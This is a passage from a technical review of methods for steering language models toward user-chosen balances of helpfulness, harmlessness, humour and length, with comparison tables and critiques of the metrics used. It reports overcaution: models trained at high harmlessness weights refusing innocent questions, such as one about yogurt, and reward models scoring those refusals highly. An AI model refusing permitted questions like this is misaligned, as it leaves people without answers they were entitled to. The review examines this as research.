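In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same input. They trained a three-billion-parameter model from scratch with a separate network that reads a list of wanted and unwanted features. The text generator can use that network's output, but nothing in the text can change that output. Their model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering on comparable open models. The experiments steered the model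 towards particular concepts and did not balance conflicting objectives. The approach also requires changes to pretraining, whereas a prefix needs only fine-tuning.

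## Ordinary instructions and product settings

Most people who want a different balance from a language model ask for it. They write "keep it short" in the request, or save such a sentence as a *custom instruction*. In every new conversation, the software adds the saved text to the model's *context*, the text from which the model predicts its next token. The model's parameters stay the same, and the instruction works only by changing the next-token probabilities, as any other text in the context does.

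Suppose a nurse saves the instruction "I work in intensive care. Give doses first and skip the general warnings." When she later asks about a sedative, the model receives the saved text along with her question. It can usually follow even instructions its developers didn't foresee, because they trained it on many examples of instructions and good responses.

Ordinary instructions and prefix conditioning both put the preference in the context, but they differ in training. MAESTRO's training rewarded the model for treating "Be 80% harmless" differently from "Be 20% harmless". General instruction training may never have included such a comparison. A custom instruction that asks for 80% brevity and 20% detail will probably produce a short answer, but asking for 70% brevity might produce the same one, because nothing ties either number to a particular length. However, an ordinary instruction can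 name any quality, including those that developers can't train a prefix for because they can't score them.

### How far a plain prompt goes

Plain prompts work well when the user wants several qualities at once and doesn't care about their exact proportions. *MATO* tested this on 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences from a set of 107. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four preferences.

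| Model | No preferences stated | Preferences in the prompt | MATO's decoding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 31% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 75% |

Stating the preferences in the prompt takes less compute than MATO's decoding. It gave more than 80% of the decoding method's improvement on the two 8B models, but less than 40% on the smallest model. A plain description seems to work better on larger models, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

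Plain prompts handle unequal weights less well. When the weights on helpfulness and humour varied, they gave high scores but a poorly spread front. *MATO* suggests that putting all the preferences in a single prompt makes it difficult for the model to capture their relative importance. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the base model covered only a fifth to a quarter of the trained model's range. That model was a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and a current model might well respond more strongly to the same words.

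*Internal steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text, doesn't reliably work better than prompting. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared the two on instruction following, tool use, reasoning, the length of reasoning, and safety awareness. No method led consistently across the three models tested, and prompting remained a strong baseline.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), prompting raised the score for the wanted behaviour only slightly, from 2.782 to 2.981 on an 8B Llama model and from 3.089 to 3.108 on a 70B one. Automatic steering of internal features raised the score by a further 0.36 points on the smaller model and 0.46 on the larger, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 19.9 and 13.5 percentage points respectively.

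### Overshoot, undershoot and side effects

An instruction can change a text by the wrong amount, and it can also change things the user wanted to keep. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured both problems by asking models to rewrite texts. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The scores therefore don't depend on a reward model, although a formula for reading difficulty only approximates what readers find hard.

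A request then amounts to a movement from the original text's scores to a set of target scores, and three measures describe how well the rewrite follows it:

- *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the target and the rewrite.
- *Miscalibration* is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested movement.
- *Orthogonality* is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the length of the actual movement. Chang and colleagues treat this movement as a side effect.

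Suppose a text scores 0.3 on reading difficulty and 0.4 on formality, and a user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The rewrite scores 0.5 on difficulty and 0.55 on formality, so its steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.15^2}=0.25$. Difficulty rises by half the requested amount, so the miscalibration is 0.5. The orthogonality is 0.6, which is the unwanted change in formality (0.15) divided by the total distance moved (0.25). An unchanged copy of the original would have a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects.

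The main test used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses. Each text had 32 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and the scoring used the same coarse steps so that models didn't lose marks for failing to guess an exact number.

Choosing the attribute levels at random gave a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, so the models followed the requests to some extent but were far from accurate. Larger models judged the amount of change better, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, so even its rewrites typically moved slightly further at right angles to the requested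 change than along it.

This number is easy to misread because the main test asked for three changes at once. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and length but gets only the extra length, orthogonality is 0.71, even though nothing the user wanted to keep has changed. The measure therefore counts both unrequested changes and requested changes made in the wrong proportions.

The evidence of unrequested changes is clearer for requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. This link also made some combinations harder to get. The median steering error was 0.404 when a request required changing difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it required changing them in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues found similar results with GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models.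 A teacher who asks these models for difficult vocabulary in a chatty style is therefore likely to get relatively poor results.

#### Better wording, more attempts and training

Better wording reduced errors in the amount of change but did not solve the side effects. Chang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B specific advice on how to make each change and removed an instruction to change nothing else. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every wording they tried.

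Generating four rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target lowered the same model's median steering error to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did so on the first attempt. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and most requests were to change one and keep the other. The values in the table are means.

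| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's low orthogonality is unimpressive because the model copied the original text outright in 13.2% of cases, and its miscalibration was close to 1, the score for leaving every text unchanged. Training ended the copying and brought the rewrites much closer to their targets, but did not reduce side effects. When Chang and colleagues penalised only side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than leaving the text unchanged.

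They also report that training almost removed the difference in side effects between requests to move the two attributes together and requests to move them apart. This happened mainly because side effects got worse for requests to move them together, with mean orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For requests to move them apart, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

#### Getting the strength right

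All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but later work has found related problems. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), a single prompt asked for text at one of five difficulty levels. The texts were roughly the right length but missed the requested difficulty band in 68% to 79% of samples. They were too easy at levels 1 and 2 and too hard at levels 3 to 5, so the models exaggerated the differences between levels.

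With emotion, the error can go the other way. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) asked DPO-trained models for particular levels of *valence*, how positive or negative a text is, and *arousal*, how calm or excited it is. The *gain* is the slope of the achieved level against the requested one, so a perfectly calibrated model has a gain of 1. The measured gain was 0.13 for arousal and 0.26 for valence, so asking for one more point of valence produced only about a quarter of a point.

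The requested and achieved valence still had a correlation of 0.94, because the texts were in nearly the right order. A measure of order, such as the Kendall's tau that He and colleagues used for MOC, can also be perfect when every change is too small. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* attributes the undershoot to the responses compared in training. If none of the candidates expresses a strong emotion, the model can't learn to prefer one that does. The undershoot was just as large when learned control tokens replaced the written request, so the wording of the prompt probably wasn't the cause.

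Adding words such as "very" may not solve the problem either. In a small test in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote positive, neutral and negative story endings, with and without "very" in the instruction. The word made little difference. The endings rarely reached either extreme and tended to be too positive. *SENSESHIFT* concludes that models are incapable of following such prompts, but that is far too strong a conclusion from a test of one old model with one automatic sentiment scorer. *SAC* (2025) found a similar limit in an existing method for giving models a personality. The prompt could indicate which trait to show but not how strongly, so *SAC* adds a five-point intensity scale.

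*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that control became steadily worse as the requested behaviour became more specific, even though each test involved only one concept.

Feedback works much better than a single instruction for properties that a program can measure. The closed-loop system measures each draft, diagnoses the error and prompts for a suitable edit, up to five times. It reached the requested band in 92.5% of cases with GPT-5 mini, 95.0% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 98.8% with Grok 4.1 Fast, after fewer than two rounds of edits on average. A similar loop for helpfulness or harmlessness would need a reward model to measure each draft, and repeated edits could then exploit that model's mistakes.

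### Sliders, menus and effort settings

A product can also offer a slider or a menu, so that users don't have to find the right words. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) shows how an enthusiasm slider changes the announcement of a campus event. At level 0, the text begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day on April 22nd." At level 1, the full stop becomes an exclamation mark. At level 3, the text begins "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference". The date and the planned activities stay the same.

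Users can't tell how a slider works by looking at it. The software might turn "enthusiasm 3" into a sentence in the context, in which case the slider has the same weaknesses as any other prompt. It might instead load a different adapter or change the token probabilities. To find out which method it uses, users need the developer's documentation or code.

A *reasoning-effort* setting controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. More reasoning can improve the answer to a hard question, but the user waits longer and someone pays for the extra tokens. This is also a trade-off between objectives, but software can count tokens and seconds exactly, without a reward model. A strict token limit caps the cost but may cut the reasoning short. Instructing the model to think briefly avoids sudden cuts, though it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay under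 any given length. *RealControlBench* tests control of reasoning length and warns that, across its tasks, more of the wanted behaviour can come with lower accuracy.

If developers release only a finished average of several models' weights, users cannot change its proportions. To let users set them, a provider would have to keep the separate experts or their adapters and combine them again for each new preference. Steering the model with text in the context is simpler to offer, because all users can share the same model weights.

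### Letting the system infer the weights

Every method with adjustable weights assumes that someone knows which weights to ask for. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, doubt that users usually do. Their example is a person seeking advice on a sensitive political topic, who would have to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their system adds a small network that predicts the weights from the request.

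They train this network on existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses, on the assumption that a preferred response already strikes a good balance for its prompt. Reward models score the preferred response $y^+$ on every objective, and a softmax turns the scores into target weights:

$$w_i^*=\frac{e^{r_i(x,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,y^+)/\tau}}$$

If the response scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau=1$, or 0.88 and 0.12 at $\tau=0.5$. The network learns to predict such weights from the prompt alone. Developers can use the predicted weights in place of random ones during training, or as a default for users who state no preference.

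This rule is weak because a high score does not show that an objective mattered. Suppose the preferred response scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and the rejected one scores 0 and 3. The two are equally harmless, so people evidently chose the more helpful one. But the formula ignores the rejected response, so it gives harmlessness a weight of 0.88. As with RMOD, the result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model.

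Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on summarisation, question answering and mathematical reasoning. They also give a proof that weights adapted to the prompt outperform fixed ones. The comparison with fixed weights does not show that inferred weights are better than those a user would have chosen. The network receives only the prompt, so it must give the same weights to a child and a lecturer who ask the same question about marketing. Lee and colleagues point out that predicting one set of weights per prompt adapts the balance to the question but does not cover a range of preferences.

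Another option is to ask users to compare responses, which is easier than giving a set of numbers. Karouzos and Aletras mention UserAlign, a method that uses these comparisons to pick a response from a pool of candidates.

### Who may lower the weight on harmlessness

If users can adjust harmlessness, they can also turn it down. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this risk in their method, LambdaMix. They recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restrict the settings where necessary. These precautions matter most for methods that accept weights outside the usual range. In logit mixing, for example, giving a negative weight to an expert trained to be harmless produced harmful answers.

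A minimum weight is the simplest restriction, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the marketing example, the answer at zero weight on harmlessness had a higher harmlessness score than the answer at equal weights. Developers therefore have to examine the responses, including the worst ones, not only the average score at each setting. Limiting a slider also achieves little if the model follows a user's typed request for the opposite.

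Developers could instead set a minimum harmlessness score and let users choose among the responses that meet it. In the earlier suitcase example, the three candidate blocks had harmlessness values of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. A minimum of 1.0 would exclude the first block, so a user who put all the weight on helpfulness would get the second, with a helpfulness value of 2.4 instead of 3.0. How well the minimum protects harmlessness depends on how accurately the value model predicts it.

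Fixing a high weight on harmlessness for everyone also has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues found that at high harmlessness weights, models trained on one common dataset refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another reward model, not used in training, penalised them. A user who turns the setting down may therefore only want an answer to an innocent question. *MATO* argues more broadly that training on feedback from many users merges their different preferences into a single signal that suits some of them badly.

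The case for user choice is strongest when the user bears the consequences, as with humour, length or tone. It is weaker for harmlessness, because a dangerous answer can hurt people who had no say in the setting. The user is also not always the right person to choose. In a homework service for children, the school or the company running it has better reasons than the pupil to set the weight on harmlessness, but could still let the pupil choose how long or playful the answers are.

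## Direct comparisons of reliability

The table lists seven studies that compare methods from more than one family on the same base model. Each study reports that its own method performed best overall. These results may still be right, but researchers know their own method best and usually put more effort into tuning it, so the cases where a rival did as well or better are especially informative.

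| Study | Own method | Rivals | Base model | Tasks | Main measures | Where a rival did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | MAESTRO (prefix) | Soups, RiC, Panacea, per-preference training | Llama 2 7B | Assistant questions, summaries | Hypervolume, worst-served preference | Summaries |
| Karouzos and Aletras, 2026 | LambdaMix (joint adapters) | Prefix conditioning, Panacea, MOC, soups, routing | Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models | Safety, mathematics, rewriting | Hypervolume, span, reversals | Olmo 3 7B, part of the rewriting task |
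| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Bone Soups | Rewarded soups, MOD, RiC | Llama 2 7B | Assistant questions, summaries | Hypervolume, controllability | Summaries |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2025 | MO-ODPO (prefix) | Soups, RiC, another prefix method | PaLM 2 | Assistant questions, summaries | Fronts, Gemini's judgments | Single-objective settings |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | CLP (joint parameters) | Rewarded soups, prefix conditioning | T5 | Summaries | Fronts, Gemini's judgments | Single-objective settings |
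| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | MOD (logit mixing) | Soups, per-preference training | Llama 2 7B and others | Assistant questions, summaries, safety | Weighted reward | Two of three tasks, against per-preference training |
| *Rewards-in-Context*, 2024 | RiC (target scores) | Soups, per-preference training | Llama 2 7B | Assistant questions, summaries | Reward scores | None reported |

### MAESTRO against soups, RiC and Panacea

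Lee and colleagues gave every method the same base model, adapter settings and training data, and report averages over five random seeds. Besides hypervolume, they measured each method's worst case, the lowest mean weighted reward across the tested settings of the preference weights. The two assistant tests below use BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume | Worst-served | Humour and helpfulness: hypervolume | Worst-served | Summaries: hypervolume | Worst-served |
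|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO beats Bone Soups on the worst-served preference by 0.35 and 0.42, much more than the standard deviation between seeds, which is below 0.13 for every method. This advantage is unsurprising because MAESTRO's training concentrates on the preferences that the model serves badly. Its advantage in hypervolume is stronger evidence because the training does not target hypervolume.

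On summaries, however, MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied in hypervolume. MAESTRO's is 0.008 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Bone Soups does better than MAESTRO on the preference each handles worst.

Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served preferences. MAESTRO has the smallest gap on BeaverTails, and RiC the smallest on summaries. They point out that a small gap can be misleading, because a model whose outputs don't depend on the weights can also have one.

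The way Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups probably affected the comparison. They left out its final step, which moves the finished soup further from the starting model, because the released code chose how far to move it using data that overlapped with the training set. Their objection is reasonable, but they tested a weaker version of the method than its designers did. They also used a skew setting of 0.7 because they found that the front collapsed at 0.6, the value the designers had recommended. MAESTRO did better than Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tried, so the choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

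### LambdaMix on four newer models

Karouzos and Aletras tested newer models and more competing methods. On some tasks, the strongest competing method was hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), a *routing* method that trains a small network to choose among already trained experts and combine them. In their version, the router combines two of three adapters. Two of the three are trained on one objective each, and the third is a merge of those two.

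These are the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Prefix" stands for prefix conditioning.

| Model | Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | LambdaMix | 0.7625 | 3.743 | 4.939 | 0, 0 |
| | Prefix | 0.4402 | 0.432 | 0.459 | 5, 5 |
| | Routing | 0.7844 | 6.110 | 6.638 | 0, 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | LambdaMix | 0.7913 | 0.787 | 0.319 | 0, 3 |
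| | Prefix | 0.7466 | 0.476 | 0.153 | 6, 3 |
| | Routing | 0.7580 | 1.041 | 0.270 | 4, 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 |
| | Prefix | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| | Routing | 0.7602 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LambdaMix | 0.8547 | 1.108 | 1.684 | 1, 0 |
| | Prefix | 0.7962 | 0.418 | 1.205 | 5, 1 |
| | Routing | 0.7657 | 0.784 | 0.558 | 5, 4 |

Eleven settings give ten steps, so a model whose scores varied at random would have about five reversals on each objective. The prefix model on Olmo had five on each. LambdaMix had at most one reversal in total on each of three models, but its harmlessness score fell in three steps on Qwen3-4B. The plain average of two experts had no reversals on Olmo, but it had eight in total on Qwen3-4B, four on Qwen3.5-9B and six on Qwen3.6-27B.

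LambdaMix leads on the two larger Qwen models whichever measure is used. For every setting of every rival, some LambdaMix setting was better on both objectives. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness scored 5.50 on helpfulness and 8.62 on harmlessness. No rival scored above 5.44 on helpfulness or 8.49 on harmlessness at any setting.

Routing did better than its rival on Olmo, with a wider range and a larger hypervolume. It also did better on mathematics with instructions for that model, by 0.558 to 0.529. Olmo is the only one of the four models without earlier chat training, which may be why training changed its answers so much. Routing starts from experts that were each trained for a full run on one objective, and this may help more when the starting model has a lot to learn. The test included only one such model, so this is a guess.

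A wide range is not always useful. On mathematics with Qwen3.6-27B, routing varied accuracy by 77 percentage points and LambdaMix by 48, but LambdaMix had the larger hypervolume (0.890 versus 0.823). Much of routing's extra range came from settings with lower accuracy.

When Qwen3.5-9B was used to rewrite comments, nine other methods had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.386), including routing (0.429) and Panacea (0.395). Without separate normalisation of the rewards, LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume, at 0.438. However, the test had only 111 comments, and a different verdict on one comment can change hypervolume by about 0.008, nearly as much as the 0.009 gap between LambdaMix's 0.438 and routing's 0.429. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated training runs, so differences this small are little evidence that one method is better than another.

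Some of the competing methods also did suspiciously badly. MOC's results were in perfect order in its designers' own tests, but on Qwen3-4B it had a hypervolume of 0.527, below the 0.620 of the model before any training. Karouzos and Aletras had adapted MOC to their own training algorithm, replacing its learned estimates of future reward with comparisons within a group of responses. When training makes a model worse, the likely cause is a poor fit between the method and the set-up, so this result is weak evidence about MOC itself.

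### Bone Soups, logit mixing and target scores

In 2025, Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soups with one method from each of three groups: ordinary soups, logit mixing (MOD) and target scores in the prompt (RiC). All used Llama 2 7B. The study's controllability score has a maximum of 1.00, and a front can have at most eleven points. Cells with three values list the three tasks in order.

| Method | Hypervolume: helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Summaries | Controllability | Points on the front |
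|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.84, 1.00, 1.00 | 11, 11, 11 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 11, 11, 11 |
| RiC | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.82 | 8, 6, 6 |

RiC has the largest hypervolume on summaries, but its controllability is 0.82 and only six of its settings lie on its front. A user could get a very good summary from RiC but would have more trouble getting the balance they asked for.

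In both these results and those of Lee and colleagues, RiC beats rewarded soups on summaries but loses to them on assistant questions. *Rewards-in-Context* itself reports a win on both, so the two independent groups contradict its result on assistant questions. One possible reason is that RiC learns mainly by imitating responses, and an ordinary dataset contains many summaries that are both faithful and well written but few answers to harmful requests that are both helpful and harmless.

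MOD and rewarded soups performed almost equally well in the 2025 tests. MOD's mean weighted reward was 8% higher than that of rewarded soups on one pair of objectives, 4% higher on another and 2% lower on the third. These results only partly conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who report that MOD improved the overall reward by 12.8% over averaged weights when three objectives had equal weights. Percentages of a reward also depend on an arbitrary zero point. A rise from 1.00 to 1.128 is a gain of 12.8%, but if the reward model added 10 to every score, the same improvement would be a gain of about 1.2%.

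Logit mixing may thus have a small advantage over plain averaging, at least on Llama 2. Neither of the two 2026 studies tested MOD, so nobody has shown whether the advantage holds on the newer Qwen or Olmo models.

### Why the studies disagree about prompt prefixes

Prefix conditioning performed best in the MAESTRO study but responded weakly to the requested weights in two others. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a prefix model mostly had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, but its results clustered in a small region. When Gemini judged the summaries, the full version of CLP had a win rate 11.6 percentage points higher than the prefix model's, and the version that mixes only attention layers had one 16.5 points higher. The prefix models in the LambdaMix study also covered a narrow range.

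Neither 2026 study tested the other's method, so the disagreement is not between two measurements of the same thing. The prefix models differed in almost every respect:

| | MAESTRO | Prefix model in the CLP study | Prefix model in the LambdaMix study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | T5, 60 million to 3 billion parameters | Olmo 3 7B, Qwen from 4B to 27B |
| Text in the prompt | Percentages, instructions and a description of each objective | The weights | One line of weights, with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" |
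| Choice of training weights | Shifts towards badly served preferences | Random, from a fixed distribution | No separate rule given |
| Training algorithm | PPO, on raw weighted rewards | REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO | GRPO, on normalised rewards |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | Not comparable (different type of model) | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | No adapter | 8 |

The amount of training probably matters. Wang and colleagues found that CLP gave good control after 10,000 steps, while the prefix model needed 60,000 and was still less steerable at 90,000. CLP learns faster because it changes the network's weights directly, whereas a prefix model must first learn that a few digits in its input should affect the whole answer. The prefix models in the LambdaMix study had only 500 updates, at a tenth of MAESTRO's learning rate, and may not have learned this. LambdaMix had the same number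 of updates, so the comparison shows that mixed adapters learn faster in this set-up, but not what either method can do after longer training.

Model size also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the CLP study, the prefix model's results collapsed to a single point at 60 million parameters and spread out much better at 770 million. In the LambdaMix study, the prefix model's harmlessness span rose from 0.15 to 0.38 to 1.21 across the three Qwen sizes, but its helpfulness span showed no such trend. MAESTRO got wide control from a seven-billion-parameter model older than all of them.

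Adversarial sampling of the training weights doesn't account for all of MAESTRO's control, since some fixed distributions also gave it well-spread fronts.

MAESTRO and LambdaMix also distribute weights differently within an update. MAESTRO draws new weights for every prompt, so each batch of 64 contains many different prefixes, and the model has to treat them differently to do well. LambdaMix uses one set of weights for all 64 responses in an update. If the prefix model in the LambdaMix study was trained the same way, each update would have rewarded it for moving towards a single balance, with no contrasting prefix in the batch. It could then have earned some of the reward by shifting all its answers at once and shifting them back later. Nobody has tested this, but the experiment would take little compute.

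The wording seems less important, because MAESTRO still responded when its prefix contained only the percentages.

Whether a span counts as weak also depends on how far training can move the model. On Qwen3-4B, Karouzos and Aletras trained five separate models with GRPO at different fixed weights, and even these spanned only 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.20 for harmlessness. The prefix model reached roughly two thirds of that helpfulness span and three quarters of the harmlessness span. On Qwen3.5-9B it reached less than 60% of the separate models' span on each objective, and on Qwen3.6-27B its harmlessness span was almost twice theirs. The poor ordering of the prefix model's results is a more serious problem than their narrow span, because a user can't count on a higher weight to move the answer in the right direction.

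The studies suggest that prefix conditioning can work well but needs more careful training than mixed adapters do. A fair test would train both methods on one recent model, tune each with the same effort and score the answers with reward models not used in training.

### What the measures miss

Hypervolume can be high even when a model barely responds to its settings. The clearest example is the LambdaMix variant trained only at equal weights. Its spans were tiny, but its hypervolume of 0.820 was higher than that of every rival method on the same model and task, and second only to that of LambdaMix itself.

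The number of tested settings also affects hypervolume. Suppose two methods reach the same straight front, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but one is tested at three evenly spaced points and the other at eleven. Measured from (0, 0), their hypervolumes are 0.25 and 0.45. In Xie and colleagues' tests on T5-large, the fronts from per-preference training had only two or three points, while those from rewarded soups had ten or eleven. The soups had a larger hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, but this doesn't show that they made better trade-offs.

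The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A always scores (4, 4), and method B offers (5, 2) and (2, 5). Measured from (1, 1), A has a hypervolume of 9 and B has 7, but measured from (−1, −1), A has 25 and B has 27. Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the worst score of any method in the comparison, so adding a very poor method would change every method's hypervolume and could change their order. Their BeaverTails result is fairly safe from this problem because MAESTRO's front lies outside the others, and a front that dominates another has at least as large a hypervolume from any reference point.

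A method can also rank best on one measure and worst on another. On summaries, Panacea had the highest mean weighted reward of the five methods (0.67) but the lowest hypervolume (0.79). It also had the largest gap between the best-served and worst-served preferences, so very high rewards at some settings may have raised its average.

#### Unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues tested whether the methods had only learned the quirks of their reward models. They scored the answers each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but RiC's front fell well inside the fronts of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

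They attribute RiC's collapse to its training, which teaches a model to reproduce text that received particular scores from particular reward models. That is plausible, but the other methods were also trained to score well on those reward models and degraded less, possibly because of the KL penalty. The BeaverTails results are more trustworthy than those on HH-RLHF, because the original harmlessness model for HH-RLHF rewarded refusals of innocent questions.

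LambdaMix has not had a comparable test on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the same reward models guided training and scored the results. Its mathematics results are more reliable in this respect because a program checked whether the answers were correct and the instructions were followed.

#### Objectives that hardly conflict

A narrow range may result from the objectives rather than the method. Lee and colleagues attribute MAESTRO's collapse on one pair of summary objectives to weak conflict between the two reward models. The reward models ranked pairs of responses in the same order 43.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

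Their explanation is incomplete, because the other pair of summary objectives had almost the same agreement, 43.6%, and MAESTRO produced a front for it. How often two reward models disagree is evidently not enough to predict how much control is possible. The size of the disagreements may also matter, as may whether the base model ever writes responses that differ on the two qualities. The most direct check is to train separate models at the two extremes. If their scores are nearly the same, a slider has little to control.

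#### Averages and single prompts

An average score can move smoothly in the requested direction while the scores of many individual answers move the wrong way. Suppose raising the weight on harmlessness raises the harmlessness score by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. The mean rises by 0.2, which counts as a success, even though the control fails on 40% of prompts. The LambdaMix answers about marketing included one such failure that the average hid. It would be useful to report the share of prompts on which the score moves in the requested direction, alongside the usual measures.

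### Human evaluation

None of the comparisons by Karouzos and Aletras, Lee and colleagues, Xie and colleagues or Wang and colleagues uses human ratings of the steered answers. Xie and colleagues list this as a limitation. They did use GPT-4 to compare Bone Soups with rewarded soups, and its judgments consistently favored Bone Soups when the objectives were factuality and relevance. Wang and colleagues recommend human evaluation before anyone applies their method to other problems.

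Judgments from a language model are a useful additional check, but they don't show that people would notice the difference between two settings. A direct test would show people two answers to the same question, one generated with a helpfulness weight of 0.3 and the other with 0.7, without saying which is which, and ask them to pick the more helpful one. If people picked the answer with the higher weight 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish this from guessing. The same test with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 would show whether users notice small steps on a slider.

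### How each family tends to fail

Experiments on several models show the problems with soups and prefixes. The evidence for logit mixing's failure is weaker and comes mostly from theory and a small demonstration with GPT-2.

| Family | Typical failure | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logit mixing | The experts agree on the next word but want to continue differently | Bland openings, or an answer that starts to help and then turns into a refusal |
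| Reward-guided decoding | One reward model has a much stronger signal than another | One objective hardly responds until its weight is very high |
| Soups of separate experts | Poor compromises and, on newer models, results in the wrong order | Middle settings disappoint, or a higher weight gives less of the requested quality |
| Jointly trained adapters | Good averages hide reversals on single prompts, and some settings produce the same result | One question gets a less careful answer at a higher harmlessness setting, or several settings give the same text |
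| Prefixes with relative weights | The model learns to ignore the numbers | Requests for 20% and 80% get nearly the same answer |
| Prefixes with target scores | The requested scores can't occur together, or the model has learned a reward model's quirks | Asking for the maximum on everything gives a one-sided answer, or a high setting brings no visible improvement |
| Ordinary instructions | The change has the wrong size or affects other qualities | A request for harder vocabulary also makes the text more formal |

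A user can check for most of these problems without a reward model by asking ten typical questions at five settings each, then ranking the five answers to each question without looking at the settings. If the software samples answers at random, each question needs several answers per setting, since two answers at the same setting may differ more than answers at neighbouring settings. The questions should include some that are harmless but sound dangerous, because a setting that makes the model refuse those may still have an excellent harmlessness score.

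## Measured costs of training, storage and generation

The cost of steering depends on the number of objectives, $M$, and the number of preference settings a provider wants to offer, $N$. $N$ grows much faster than $M$. Lee et al. and Lin et al. count the models that many of these methods train and run. In the table below, a *pass* is one run of a network to score the next token.

| Family | Training runs | Stored weights | Passes per token | When a user changes the weights |
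|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-preference training | $N$ | $N$ models | 1 | Load another model |
| Soups | $M$ | $M$ experts | 1 | Average the experts again |
| Logit mixing | $M$ | $M$ experts | $M$ | Change $M$ multipliers |
| GenARM | $M$ reward models | Base model and $M$ reward models | $1+M$ | Change $M$ exponents |
| PARM | 1 reward model | Base model and 1 reward model | 2 | Recompute a small matrix for each adapted layer |
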